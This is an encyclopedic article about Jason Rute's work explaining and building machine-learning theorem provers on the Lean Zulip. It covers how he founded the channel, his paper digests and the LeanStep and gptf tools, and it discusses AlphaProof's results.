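# Jason Rute and the discussion of machine learning on the Lean Zulip

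## Who is Jason Rute, and how did the Lean channel on machine learning begin?

Jason Rute is a mathematician turned machine-learning researcher who works on artificial intelligence for mathematics. Since 2019 he has explained and questioned research on AI theorem proving in the public chat of Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof. On 14 January 2020 he started the chat's "Machine Learning for Theorem Proving" channel. He was then working outside the field, as a data scientist for a company that modelled crops.

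### Proof as search

A user of Lean states a theorem and then has to supply a proof that the program accepts. Usually the user does this with tactics, commands that transform or close the current goal, the goal being whatever remains to prove. Rute (2020), in *ML for Lean*, worked with a very small example, the fact that m + n = n + m for all natural numbers m and n. In Lean 3, the version then in use, his proof takes three commands:

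```
example : ∀ m n : nat, m + n = n + m :=
begin intro; intro; simp end
```

Each `intro` removes one variable from the "for all" and fixes it, so the goal becomes m + n = n + m for a particular m and n. Then `simp` rewrites the goal using known facts until nothing remains to prove. If the user tries the tactic `refl` instead of `simp`, Lean returns an error, because `refl` works only if both sides are equal by definition. The tactic `induction n` succeeds but replaces the goal with two new ones. The user must then prove that m + 0 = 0 + m and that the equation holds for the successor of n if it holds for n.

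A tactic can contain a bug or be chosen by guesswork without doing any harm, because tactics only assemble a formal proof, and the kernel, the small core of Lean that makes the final check, goes through that proof before Lean accepts the theorem. This suits machine learning, because a model can fail nine times and the theorem as stated still has a proof if the kernel accepts the tenth attempt. The abstract of *Proving Theorems with Lean and Machine Learning*, a 2026 ICML tutorial, gives a related motive: AI systems can now write mathematics, but errors may sit deep in the reasoning, and checking by hand takes time and expertise.

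Most of the known facts come from mathlib, Lean's large, community-maintained library of formalized mathematics. Without it, every user would have to build algebra and analysis from the axioms.

In *AI and theorem proving* (2019), Rute explained that a tactic proof is a path through a tree. Each node is a set of open goals, each edge is a possible tactic, and the search ends at a node with no goals left. If thirty tactics are worth trying at every step, a four-step proof is one of 30⁴, or 810,000, possible sequences. If a model can reliably put a right tactic among its first three suggestions, only 3⁴, or 81, sequences remain. A model can also estimate how promising each node is, so that the search can prioritize the most promising ones. Researchers call the ranking of tactics a policy and the estimate a value. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero learned both, and Rute argued that its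 method had less to do with games than with training an agent to search a tree.

The actual number is higher than thirty, because many tactics take arguments, often the name of a fact from the library, and every fact the search may cite adds another edge. Choosing the few facts that may help is called premise selection.

### The Lean Zulip

Lean's users talk to one another on the Lean Zulip, an independently run chat server. Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, calls it the "central hub for everything Lean" on its *Community* page. The community moved there from Gitter, another chat service, in early 2018, according to a testimonial that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gave to Zulip, the maker of the software. Many people who work together there know each other only through the server. Zulip's *Case study* of the community describes one verification project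 with ten authors, most of whom had never met.

The server has channels (formerly "streams"), and every message in a channel belongs to a named topic. People can resume a topic after months of silence, with all the earlier messages still above the new ones. Rute's first topic on AI ran in this way from May to October 2019.

Anyone can read the public channels without logging in. The Lean community also publishes a plain copy of them on its own website, with the writer's name and the time, to the minute, above each message. The index page for a channel, such as Lean community's *Lean Together 2026* (2026), lists each topic with its number of messages and the date of the latest. This archive lets readers follow, years later, who said what to whom. But topics on the server can disappear or be renamed or moved, so an archived page shows a conversation as it stood on the day it was copied, and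 a message may appear under a heading that someone chose after it was posted.

### From algorithmic randomness to Mistral

Rute first met formal proof before graduate school, on the Flyspeck project, which aimed to check by computer Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture says that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the familiar pyramid of oranges. Rute wrote formal proofs for the project in HOL Light, another proof assistant, and then, by his own account, lost interest in the subject. The project's 2017 paper lists him among its 22 authors. Two of the others, Josef Urban and Cezary Kaliszyk, ran the laboratories that he later told Lean users were "leading the charge" in AI for theorem proving.

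According to *Jason Rute CV*, Rute did his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University from 2008 to 2013, under the logician Jeremy Avigad. He worked in computability theory, studying algorithmic randomness (what it means for a single infinite sequence to be random) and how much of analysis and probability can be done by computation. He then held research posts at the University of Hawaii and Pennsylvania State University. In April 2018 he became lead data scientist at CIBO Technologies, where he worked on agricultural statistics and the calibration of crop models.

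He had that job when he introduced himself on the Lean Zulip on 19 May 2019 as "a former mathematician turned data scientist". He noted that he was an academic sibling of a couple of people already there, because Avigad had supervised him. He said that he followed AI for theorem proving closely but was "only an interested outsider" who took no part in the research.

That description was accurate for less than two years. By early 2021 he was a co-author of machine-learning provers for Lean and was giving talks about them. In January he spoke at the community's Lean Together meeting, as he announced in *Lean Together 2021 ML talks* (2021). In March he spoke at a Harvard seminar, with a live demonstration, as he wrote in *New Technologies in Mathematics Seminar at Harvard* (2021). In November 2021 he left CIBO for the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, where his main prover was for Coq (since renamed Rocq),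 a rival of Lean. In the years that followed, he examined other people's provers with the experience of building them himself.

He has since moved again. On his Bluesky profile, where the latest post dates from July 2025, Rute describes himself as an AI researcher at the French company Mistral AI and lists IBM Research as a former employer. *Magistral*, the company's June 2025 paper on its reasoning model, lists him as one of 19 core contributors (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). Later, when GasStationManager (2026) looked for collaborators on the Lean Zulip to formalize the theory behind machine learning, in *Theorem Proving for Machine Learning*, Rute recommended a project by "my previous colleagues at IBM Research". His CV still gives the IBM post as current, but it lists a January 2025 talk as upcoming, so it is older than the move.

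### The first hour of the channel

In 2019, Rute made all his posts in the general channel. On 4 January 2020 he opened a second topic there because the first had "got a bit large". He filled the new topic, *AI and theorem proving continued* (2020), with short notes on papers from the preceding months. Ten days later he created a separate channel for the subject.

The channel's first argument was about its name, which contained both "AI" and "ML". At 00:19 on 14 January, Daniel Selsam, a researcher who had written Python bindings for Lean, wrote that he preferred people not to say "AI" when they meant machine learning (Selsam 2020, *curmudgeoning*). Rute asked whether it helped that the name had both. Selsam replied by asking what was relevant in AI \ (TP ∪ ML), the part of artificial intelligence that belongs to neither theorem proving nor machine learning.

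Mario Carneiro, one of mathlib's leading developers, answered that older, symbolic AI was valuable for theorem proving without being machine learning, and gave automated theorem provers as his example. Selsam had already counted those under theorem proving. Though the disagreement was small, a channel for "AI" would have included hand-written search methods, which a channel for "machine learning" seems to leave out. Selsam soon withdrew, saying that he had not meant to annoy anyone and that wit was hard to read in a text-only chat.

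Rute was happy to change the name, but he couldn't edit it or even correct a typo in the channel's description. Simon Hudon, another Lean developer, thought the only solution was to create a new channel, though some people might stay in the old one. Selsam knew that Sebastian Ullrich could rename the channel, but Ullrich was in Europe and probably asleep. So at 00:41 Rute created a second channel, number 219942, named "Machine Learning for Theorem Proving", and told everyone to use it.

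Eleven minutes later Carneiro wrote that he could rename and delete channels himself, but he disliked the change. If the only interesting AI systems turned out to use machine learning, he would accept that, but he saw no reason to declare it at the outset. Rute proposed that Carneiro delete the duplicate and give its name to the original. At 00:59 Rute thanked him. Carneiro never wrote down what he had done, but he seems to have followed the proposal. In the list of public channels that Zulip generates for the server, "Machine Learning for Theorem Proving" has the number 219941, one below the duplicate's, which makes it fairly clear that the original channel survived under the new name.

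### Busy years, a farewell and a return

Rute posted a great deal over the next two years. Four days after the founding, he opened a topic on how to connect Lean to machine-learning systems, and within two weeks he had a working prototype of one such connection. He did this alongside his job, and mentioned in *CICM Machine Learning and Theorem Proving Session* (2020) that he took half a day off work for a conference session that July. By the following spring, other people were sending newcomers to the channel. When liu (2021) told the server's new members about an interest in automating proofs in *introducting myself*, Alex J. Best pointed out the channel and added that one probably had to subscribe to it separately.

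On 1 November 2021, Rute announced in *Parting gift of my notes* that "a new great opportunity" would prevent him from posting as much as before, and perhaps from sharing his thoughts as freely. He did not name the opportunity, but his job at the MIT-IBM laboratory began that month. He also put his private notes on AI for theorem proving in a public GitHub repository, warning that they were "extremely rough, and mostly meandering". He thought the section on search was the part worth reading.

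He had only promised to post less, and no single message marks his return. In February 2023, as a researcher from IBM, he gave an overview of the field, *Deep learning in interactive theorem proving* (2023), at a workshop in Los Angeles. By December 2023 he was looking after the channel again, and he was still posting in it in February 2026.

### What curating meant

For example, one afternoon in December 2023, a member asked Rute in a discussion of a new paper where he found such papers. Rute thought the question deserved its own topic, so he started *Paper feed* (fzyzcjy, 2023) from his phone and listed his sources there. He had a Google Scholar alert for "machine learning" with "theorem proving", and a feed from the preprint server arXiv that caught papers combining a term for theorem proving with a term such as "neural", "transformers" or "language model". He also looked through the submissions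 to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and the programmes of two specialist meetings, MATH-AI and AITP. He followed several researchers on Twitter and singled out the account of Albert Jiang, later his fellow contributor at Mistral. A few minutes later, he moved five messages from the old discussion into the new topic.

In the same conversation, people discussed whether the community should keep a list of papers. Adam Topaz suggested a section on the Lean website, and Alex Sanchez-Stern wanted a list that covered every proof assistant, since the techniques carry over. Rute had once tried to make a complete list, which stopped at 2022. He had found it hard to decide what to include, because some papers concern automated proving without any learning, others concern learning and mathematics without formal proof, and some results appear only in two-page conference abstracts. Six months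 later, in *AI for Mathematics (AI4Math) Papers* (2024), he pointed the channel to a list that someone else was keeping mostly up to date.

He didn't need an official role to do any of this, and there is no good evidence that he had one. In January 2020 he could not rename the channel he had just created. By 2023 he could move other people's messages between topics, but a Zulip server can allow ordinary members to do that. Neither he nor anyone else calls him a moderator in these threads.

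### The channels beside it in 2026

By August 2026 the server had several other public channels for AI. Six of them have consecutive numbers, 583336 to 583341, which suggests that somebody created them together:

- Autoformalization, for the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language such as Lean
- Research on ML and Lean
- Prompting, skills, and agent tools
- AI authored projects
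- Aristotle, which shares its name with an AI prover from the company Harmonic
- Model comparisons for Lean

Judging by their names, most of these channels are for people who use AI to write Lean, which few people did when Rute started his channel. "Research on ML and Lean" is the closest to his original subject. One AI channel, "IMO-grand-challenge" (208328), has a lower number than Rute's, so it is probably older. It is named after a challenge to build an AI that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

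## How did Rute explain research papers and answer questions?

Along with his introduction on 19 May 2019, Rute posted a survey of AI for theorem proving in the Lean server's general channel. He began with talks and lectures for newcomers, went through the systems research groups had released, and described what he thought was holding the field back. He apologized for the survey's length and acknowledged gaps in his knowledge. For example, he listed PSL, a tool for the proof assistant Isabelle, but said he didn't know much about it.

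### From games to proofs

Someone had asked in another channel whether AlphaZero's methods would work for theorem proving. Rute answered by comparing ways to search a tree. Traditional game programs look ahead to a certain depth, score the positions they reach with hand-written rules and prune heavily. He thought automated theorem provers searched in a very similar way. Monte Carlo tree search samples paths and, in its basic form, plays each one out at random to the end of the game to see who wins. AlphaZero replaces the random play with its learned value estimate.

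Rute wrote that AlphaZero's value estimate helps wherever end states are sparse. A random game of Go always finishes with a result, which gives the search some information, but a random string of tactics hardly ever finishes a proof. A prover therefore needs a way to judge an unfinished proof, and the value estimate provides one.

Three weeks later, just after watching an interview with Christian Szegedy, whose group at Google was building provers, Rute noticed a flaw in the comparison between games and proofs. In a game, he wrote, small differences between positions matter because an opponent can exploit them. A proof has no opponent and many routes lead to the goal, so exploring one branch should reveal a lot about similar branches. Monte Carlo tree search did not use that information. He returned to this point in 2024.

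### One template for four systems

After the survey, Jesse Michael Han said it would be nice to compare provers that work by low-level logical rules with provers that choose tactics. Rute replied within six hours. The main ideas were similar, he wrote, because both kinds modify the goal step by step until they have solved it. He then described four systems under the same headings. His entries for two of them, TacticToe and Google's HOList, come to this:

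| | TacticToe | HOList |
|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant | HOL4 | HOL Light |
| Search space | Lists of open goals; each move is a tactic, which may take arguments, fail or do nothing | Goals; each move is a tactic plus the facts it cites |
| Search algorithm | AlphaZero-style Monte Carlo tree search | Breadth-first search, with a limit on tactics per goal and a neural network to rank them |
| Learning method | A curated database of tactics; hand-made features measure how closely the current goal resembles earlier ones | Neural networks that learn first from human proofs, then by trial and error |
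| Data | Human proofs, which he assumed came from the HOL4 library | HOL Light's core library, complex analysis and Flyspeck |
| What prevents use in Lean? | Mostly engineering, but a lot of it | A lot of engineering, plus a different logic and different tactics |

The other two were rlCoP, which learned to prove first-order statements without seeing any human proofs, and GamePad, a toolkit for Coq that did not yet include a prover. In the last row, which mattered most to Lean users, Rute gave nearly the same answer throughout, that the ideas would carry over if somebody did the engineering. He also marked the entries he was unsure of. He wrote that there was a lot he didn't yet understand about how TacticToe learned, and he was guessing at the type of neural network in HOList.

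The template has no row for how many theorems each system proved.

### The digests

In his October 2019 digest, Rute explained why he put little weight on raw accuracy numbers. He described a new prover for Metamath, a proof assistant with a very simple logic, that proved about 20% of the theorems in Metamath's library. He thought this might be quite good, even though it sounds low, because Metamath has no tactics or other automation. He could not compare the prover with those for other systems because there were no uniform benchmarks. He added that raw accuracy numbers "are not very meaningful to practitioners".

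Rute made that remark in brackets and did not argue for it, but years later he built a talk for Lean users around it. In *The Last Mile*, he noted that AI could prove at least 48% of the theorems in some libraries and could solve competition problems, and he asked why proof assistant users still had no AI assistants. He called himself "one of the worst offenders".

Most of the October digest was about Szegedy's group. Szegedy had published a plan for training two systems together, one to translate mathematical papers into formal statements and the other to prove them. A successful proof would reward the translator, and each new proof would become training data for the prover. Rute suggested starting with an easier task, translating between the libraries of existing proof assistants. Szegedy replied in the thread that his group had considered this, but couldn't yet tell whether it would be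 a useful test or a detour. Another reader, Reid Barton, wondered whether the plan meant feeding in papers as images, and Bryan Gin-ge Chen found the passage in the paper confirming that it did.

Rute was good at explaining why a technical result might matter. Another paper from the group showed that a network could turn a formula into a list of numbers and then carry out several rewriting steps on the numbers alone. Rute explained that a prover normally runs a large network to produce those numbers and a small one to choose the next tactic. If the prover can update the numbers directly, it doesn't have to run the large network at every step.

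The January 2020 digest was more uneven. Rute gave a careful account of an IBM paper on networks for formulas, explaining that formulas suit networks built for trees or graphs, just as images suit networks built for grids. He gave at most a few sentences each to five papers from the Innsbruck and Prague laboratories, which he admitted he had not read completely. Similarly, in June, in *Papers on Neural Conjecturing*, Rute (2020) announced two papers on networks that generate mathematical statements and said he still had to read both more closely. These posts were more useful as guides to what to read than as reviews.

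### The argument with Tim Daly

Szegedy's plan also started the longest argument in the 2019 thread. Tim Daly, who had written a rule-based AI language that IBM used to configure mainframes, objected that mathematicians spend much of their effort finding the right definitions. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, might spot patterns in proofs and turn them into tactics, but Daly could not see what pattern would lead to a new definition.

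Szegedy answered that a network can generate things as well as recognize them. A good definition compresses mathematics by making existing statements special cases of one idea or by shortening their proofs, and a program can search for such definitions. When Daly repeated that theorem proving "is not pattern recognition", Szegedy asked whether making photorealistic faces was. Daly replied that the face generators had learned from millions of faces, and mathematics does not have millions of near-identical definitions. This was his best argument because it does not depend on what counts as a pattern. Nobody in the thread answered it directly, though a program that searched for compression might not need such examples.

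Rute agreed with Daly that definitions and lemmas were the hardest part, and he was not convinced that Szegedy's group had thought the problem through. But he was more hopeful, and drew a comparison with AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. Sceptics said that it couldn't plan or strategize, and people still beat it regularly, yet it had got a long way with techniques borrowed from other fields. He wanted to see how far the same techniques would go in mathematics before anyone ruled them out. He also pointed out that every project he had mentioned relied on symbolic reasoning, and the field excited him because it combined this with deep learning.

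Rute was less convincing when he listed curiosity, imagination and "day dreaming" among the things researchers were building into their programs. Daly recalled simple mechanical mice that researchers had labelled "shy" because they avoided light, and asked for code instead of labels. Rute went back and linked the words to papers.

Daly suspected that random walks and two unsolved problems, the Collatz and Andrews–Curtis conjectures, were all instances of some deeper mathematics. Daly said that to be persuasive, a program would have to suggest the common idea, invent definitions and notation for it, and prove both the general result and the particular cases.

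### Answering a newcomer, and questioning a wish

In November 2020, Aidan Swope asked in *HOList or Lean?* which system to use for research on learned proof search (Swope 2020). Swope knew Lean better, but HOList came with a fixed training set and a leaderboard. Kevin Lacker answered first, warning that Lean 3 was slow to connect to outside programs, that only one group at Google used HOList, and that the group might abandon it.

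Rute answered that machine learning for Lean would be "bleeding edge", with no good interface or dataset yet. He said that HOList and CoqGym, a similar toolkit for Coq, had some of the best data, although nobody except their developers used them, and he didn't try to persuade Swope to use Lean instead. He also asked Swope what a Lean interface should provide, because he and a few others wanted to build one. Swope leaned towards HOList, partly for speed. Six months later, Rute wrote in the same thread that he and his colleagues now had two Lean datasets, a trained model and a tactic that let users call the model.

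Andy Jiang (2025), in *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025*, invited guesses about how AI would do at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). After OpenAI announced its result in July, Chris Birkbeck said he wanted the company to use its computing power on a collection of open conjectures stated in Lean. Rute again answered with a question, asking whether Birkbeck would read a claimed solution if it came in English. Rute thought such a system would have to be right often enough to be worth reading, or else filter out its own wrong answers. Birkbeck said he would give it perhaps ten minutes, Jiang said he would read at least the first attempt, and Martin Dvořák said no.

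By 2025, other people were also explaining the basics. TongKe Xue (2025), in *any "open training data; open training code" IMO solvers ?*, was puzzled that a method for a fixed-size Go board could handle proof states of any length. Gerben Koopman explained that a language model writes the next tactic as text, Lean accepts or rejects it, and a tree search can keep several branches open. Rute did not take part, but Koopman recommended one of Rute's provers, Graph2Tac, as an example for Lean, though it was for Coq.

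### Learning while proving

On 25 July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had solved four of the six problems at that year's IMO. The company did not publish AlphaProof's method until November 2025. Part of the method was to use reinforcement learning, which is learning from the success of one's own attempts, while working on a contest problem. Three days after the announcement, Rute (2024) explained in *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem* why this was likely to be powerful.

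Rute argued that other methods wasted work. Many provers asked a language model for one complete proof after another, without using anything from the previous attempt. A tree search does somewhat better because its branches share their opening steps, but one branch can still get stuck on nearly the same goal that stopped another, an objection he had raised in 2019. Reinforcement learning would let the prover record which goals it could solve and how, prune unpromising paths and share what it found across many searches. He knew of only one earlier paper, *TacticZero*, that had used reinforcement learning to prove a single theorem.

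The next day he guessed that the "variations" in DeepMind's announcement gave the system a mixture of easy and hard problems to learn from. A week later he reported on a podcast in which DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli described variants restricted to even numbers or numbers below some limit. Kohli also said that earlier approaches could not solve the problems even with months of computing. Rute concluded that learning from variants was probably the main advance.

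*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) confirmed most of this. For each hard problem, AlphaProof generates hundreds of thousands of variants, including simpler cases, generalizations and possible lemmas, and trains a specialist copy of its network on these variants and the original problem. At the 2024 IMO, this process took two to three days for each of the three problems it solved.

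Rute was only partly right about pruning. AlphaProof updates its network only on successful proofs and disproofs, so it does not learn directly from dead ends.

His claim about efficiency is harder to judge. On 258 past IMO problems, AlphaProof solved 43.7% with 12 hours of search per problem on one of Google's TPU chips, and 58.3% with 500 chip-days of learning. On 189 Putnam problems, it went from 39.4% to 56.1%. But the learning used a thousand times as much chip time as the search. Increasing plain search from two minutes to 12 hours, a factor of 360, added 10.5 points on the IMO problems. If each further tenfold increase helped as much, a thousand times more search would add about 12 points, compared with the 14.6 that learning added. Kohli's remark suggests that search would level off well before then, but the published search results stop at 12 hours. Rute had hoped the paper would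 include experiments on this question. Wieser (2025) opened a thread in the channel, *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, on the day the paper appeared, but Rute had not posted in it by the end of February 2026.

### What he expected in 2019

In May 2019 Rute wrote that "in the end neural networks will win", although many of the best provers, including TacticToe, still used hand-made features because networks were too slow. He argued that a network slows each step by a fixed factor but shrinks the search exponentially. In the four-step proof described earlier, cutting thirty candidate tactics to three makes the search ten thousand times smaller, so a network could take a hundred times as long per step and still finish much sooner. He was right. AlphaProof runs on a network with three billion parameters, and according to Aarhus University, the strongest systems of 2026 are typically built on general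 language models such as GPT Pro and Gemini Pro.

Rute was wrong about which kind of network would prevail. In 2019 he thought graph networks suited formulas better than networks that read strings of symbols, because a graph can link each variable to the "for all" that introduces it, though he said the idea needed more experiments. In May 2021, Stanislas Polu of OpenAI bet in Swope's thread that there would be little demand for structured formats now that the transformer, the network behind modern language models, existed. Rute doubted that plain text was always the best choice, because it discards useful information, but he granted that it allowed "very powerful and flexible pre-training".

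That advantage turned out to matter more. AlphaProof, a transformer trained on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematics, takes Lean's goals as ordinary text. Rute kept working on graphs. He, Olšák and colleagues built a graph-based prover for Coq, *Graph2Tac* (2024). In *Announcing Graph2Tac, a prover based on Tactician's new API* (2024), Rute presented it to the channel as state of the art for projects with definitions it had not seen in training. Smaller projects such as *Nazrin* (2026), which applies graph networks to Lean 4, still use the approach.

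Tree search has also become less central than his survey suggested. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that some recent provers replace explicit search with the model's own reasoning.

Rute also thought that practical help, such as faster solvers and tactics that fill in the obvious steps, would probably arrive before AI could prove Olympiad problems, formalize the papers on arXiv or solve really hard research problems. For the Olympiad, the order was closer to the reverse, since AI could already solve competition problems when he was still asking, in *The Last Mile*, for assistants that worked for real users. By 2026, according to the ICML tutorial, AI systems had reached gold-medal level at the IMO with proofs that Lean had checked. He was closer to right in 2020, when he told Swope that learning from human-written Lean proofs would not get very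 far with Olympiad problems. AlphaProof learned from about 300,000 steps of such proofs, but it did most of its learning on some 80 million problems that a language model had translated into Lean.

In October 2019, Rute told Daly that the field was on the right track "even if there is still decades of research needed". AI started settling open problems less than seven years later. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues tested a system on 353 open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The system resolved nine, at a few hundred dollars per problem, and also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. A basic program that alternated between a language model and Lean solved the same nine, but cost more on the hardest. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*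 = RE* (September 2026) is about translating a research-level theorem from quantum complexity theory into formal mathematics.

Daly had asked for a program that finds the common idea itself and invents the definitions to express it. These results do not meet that test, because people had supplied the problems and the theorem.

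## How did he connect machine-learning researchers with Lean developers and users?

On 18 January 2020 Rute asked in his new channel how to connect a machine-learning system to Lean. Lean's developers had designed it for people typing in an editor, while the researchers who trained provers mostly worked in Python and with other proof assistants. He listed four things that a learning system would need:

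- Tactics that call a model, so that people can use it while writing a proof. Gabriel Ebner had a prototype tactic, `hammer`, that already did something similar with outside provers.
- Records of dependencies, meaning a list of the library's theorems and the earlier facts that each proof uses.
- Recorded tactic proofs, from which a model can learn what people do at each step. Rute marked this as optional and had no idea how hard it would be.
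- Control from outside, so that a Python program can try a tactic and see the result.

He took Google's HOList as his model for controlling Lean from an outside program. A program that uses HOList sends three kinds of request to a copy of HOL Light. An `ApplyTactic` request contains a goal and a tactic, and HOL Light returns either a failure or the new list of goals. `VerifyProof` checks whether a list of tactics proves a theorem. `RegisterTheorem` makes a theorem available for later proofs to cite.

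Rute tried Selsam's old Python bindings but couldn't install them. Bryan Gin-ge Chen then offered help with Lean's server mode, which an editor communicates with as the user types, and explained how to watch its messages in a web browser. Rute saw that server mode relied mainly on one command, `sync`, which sends the server the full text of a file and returns any error messages.

### Three requests in Lean code

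Suppose a learning program wants to try `induction n` on the goal m + n = n + m. It writes a file in which that tactic is the entire proof:

```
example (m n : ℕ) : m + n = n + m :=
begin induction n end
```

Lean reports an error because the proof is unfinished, but the message includes the two remaining goals. To do the job of `ApplyTactic`, the program reads these goals, picks one and writes it into a new file with the next tactic. If a tactic fails, as `refl` would here, the program drops that branch.

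`VerifyProof` is simpler. The program writes out the whole proof, such as `intro; intro; simp`, and checks that no error comes back. For `RegisterTheorem` it adds a theorem under a name that nothing else uses, either with its proof or with `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts where a proof is missing:

```
theorem thm_1862938746298 (m n : ℕ) : m + n = n + m := sorry
```

Rute thought this would get 90% of the way to HOList's interface, though he added that the other 10% might take 90% of the time.

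Christian Szegedy, whose group had built HOList, replied the same day that his team would be very happy to support the work. He had asked Selsam about it in October, and Selsam had advised him to wait for Lean 4. Minchao Wu had already linked Lean to Mathematica through the server, but he and Jesse Michael Han had also decided to wait. Rute understood why Microsoft Research, which was developing Lean 4, would not want to spend time on Lean 3. But a large community was using Lean 3, and he thought a rough interface would at least show what Lean 4 should provide. Simon Hudon, who was working on both versions, agreed.

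### A tenth of a second

By 25 January Rute could send Lean a goal and a tactic and get an answer, but each call took about 100 milliseconds, so a search that tried 10,000 tactics would take nearly 17 minutes. Rute thought Google could tolerate the delay, but it would make it hard for "us mere mortals to do cool stuff". A faster command existed, but its replies often described an earlier version of the file.

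Later that day he put about 32 goals and tactics into each file, and the time per tactic fell to about 7 milliseconds, or 70 seconds for the 10,000 tactics. HOList took about 3 milliseconds per tactic without any batching, or 30 seconds for the same number. Szegedy wasn't worried even about the original figure, because his group allowed up to five seconds for a proof attempt, and below one second its neural networks became the bottleneck.

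Mario Carneiro thought it would be more sustainable to change Lean itself so that outside programs could call it directly. "I was worried someone would say that," Rute replied. He did not plan to work on Lean's C++ code, but he encouraged anyone else who wanted to try.

### What was wrong with the prototype

Rute published his prototype on 28 January, with a simple breadth-first prover as an example. Within hours he was studying Wu's code for listing every theorem in Lean, and it showed him that his own program could not handle many of them. "I was too quick to claim victory," he wrote. He had found three main faults:

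- Lean could not always read its own output. It prints the empty list of characters as `list.nil char`, for example, but rejects that text as input because it expects to work out `char` for itself.
- Lean sorts types into levels called universes. General theorems contain variables for these levels, and Lean complained about them because the new file did not declare them.
- Lean fills in some facts from the surrounding code, such as how to decide whether a condition holds. When the program moved a goal into an empty file, Lean could no longer find them.

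Wu said this was partly why he preferred to wait for Lean 4. He recommended a program written in Lean that would manage the goals and give Python only what it needed. When Rute asked what Lean 4 would offer that Lean 3 didn't, Wu answered, "I don't know, either", though he hoped for better-documented access to Lean's internals. By mid-February Rute had fixed much of the trouble by making Lean print every detail and by adding universes to his interface.

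Stanislas Polu of OpenAI wanted the recorded proofs that Rute had called optional. Rute doubted that Lean 3 could record proofs at the level of tactics, and he knew that Google's group needed only the statements of theorems. Polu thought relying on Google's approach would be a mistake, and he pointed to a tool by Patrick Massot that already queried the server for the goals at each line of a proof. Rute changed his mind, and by 23 February he had published a script that did this for all the Lean files. Polu was the first to ask for the data.

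That May, Rute told another researcher that he wanted one system that could both train models and help people inside Lean. He had seen many good researchers try HOList and give up, and he blamed Google's lack of interest in documenting it.

### LeanStep and lean-gptf

In January 2021, Rute presented a dataset in *LeanStep* that he had built with Han, Polu, Edward Ayers and Yuhuai Wu. It contained 138,720 goals, each paired with the tactic a person had used. Lean 3 ran a small function around each tactic step. Because that function was written in Lean, a script could record the data by altering it to print the goals while mathlib compiled, without using the server or C++. When Kripner (2025) asked in *Building proof trees from tactic proofs* how to recover the branches of a proof, Rute described this method and shared the code. He thought it had worked in about 90% of cases.

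Two weeks after the talk, Han (2021), in *Lean GPT-f beta*, invited Lean users to try `gptf`, a tactic that sent the current goal to a model at OpenAI. Commelin (2021) had already started a discussion, *LeanStep (Jason + Jesse's talk)*, by praising one of the generated proofs. Jeremy Avigad wrote there that he knew when to use `intro` and `cases`, and that he wanted suggestions of theorems and rewriting rules. Massot had said the same during the talk, and Polu promised to work on it. Reid Barton suggested judging the tool by how much it shortened people's proofs rather than by how many theorems it could prove alone.

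The people most likely to benefit from `gptf` had trouble using it. Kim Morrison, who worked on mathlib, pointed out that the installation instructions did not suit anyone working on the library. A day later, Rute (2021) worked out in *Using gptf in mathlib development* that `gptf` depended on mathlib, so mathlib could not depend on `gptf`. He offered to remove the dependency or move the tactic into a branch of mathlib, whichever was "most likely to get folks using it".

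The team also needed more training data, because a large language model soon memorizes a dataset of this size. *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (Han, Rute and colleagues, 2021) describes how they extracted more from the proofs that Lean stores. Lean turns every proof, however it is written, into a proof term, a single expression that the kernel checks. A program can blank out part of that expression and use the type of the missing part as a goal and the part itself as the answer, so one proof yields many training examples. The team created nine kinds of task, such as predicting the next lemma or guessing a theorem's name from its statement, and trained the model on them alongside ordinary tactic prediction.

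To prove a theorem, their program always extended the most promising partial proof first, and it gave up after 512 rounds or ten minutes.

| Method | 3,071 test theorems from mathlib | 2,807 theorems added to mathlib later |
|---|---|---|
| `refl` alone | 1.1% | 11.6% |
| Search with a fixed list of tactics | 9.9% | 21.8% |
| Model trained without the extra exercises | 32.2% | Not reported |
| Model trained with them | 48.4% | 37.1% |

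The later theorems are a stricter test because many involve definitions the model had never seen, although some were trivial enough for `refl` to prove. The team also checked whether the exercises helped only by making the model memorize less. A standard method of reducing memorization raised the score to just 33.6%, so the model seems to have learned something from the exercises. It had 837 million parameters, less than a third as many as AlphaProof.

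By 15 February 2021, Han had counted 36 changes to mathlib with `gptf` as a co-author. Han and colleagues attribute 19 such changes to checking a sample of the model's shorter proofs by hand, so the count does not show that many users had adopted the tactic.

Polu clearly got his first Lean data from Rute through the January 2020 thread, but the evidence that anything more came out of it is circumstantial. Three of the paper's five authors (Rute, Han and Polu) posted there, and Polu was still using the output of Rute's script in August. The paper also thanks Szegedy for many hours of discussion and Carneiro for feedback. But Han and Rute had talked about Lean's theorems before Rute posted the prototype, and nobody in the thread proposed forming a team. The final recording method was also different, though Barton had suggested something similar in February 2020, when he mentioned replacing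 Lean's tactic code with one's own version. As late as November, Rute told Swope that Lean had no good interface or dataset.

In May 2021 Carneiro proposed in Swope's thread that machine-learning researchers write down their requirements so that proof-assistant developers could meet them. Polu answered that the LeanStep code already served as "a good specification by example". Rute had heard that Lean 4 would have a built-in way to record tactics. Carneiro was right that the lasting solution would be inside Lean. By 2025, according to Kripner, tools such as LeanDojo were extracting proof steps from information that Lean 4 produces while it processes a file.

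### A beginner's puzzle

On 13 December 2024, Ericson (2024) reported in *Simple but hard puzzler for LLMs* that five chatbots had failed to prove a simple fact about lists. Alex Meiburg noticed that Ericson had mistyped the statement. `exact?`, a tactic that searches the library, immediately proved the corrected version. Rute still found the discussion valuable and asked for "a lot more in-the-trenches AI for Lean", including what worked, which easy problems the models couldn't solve and what tips regular users had.

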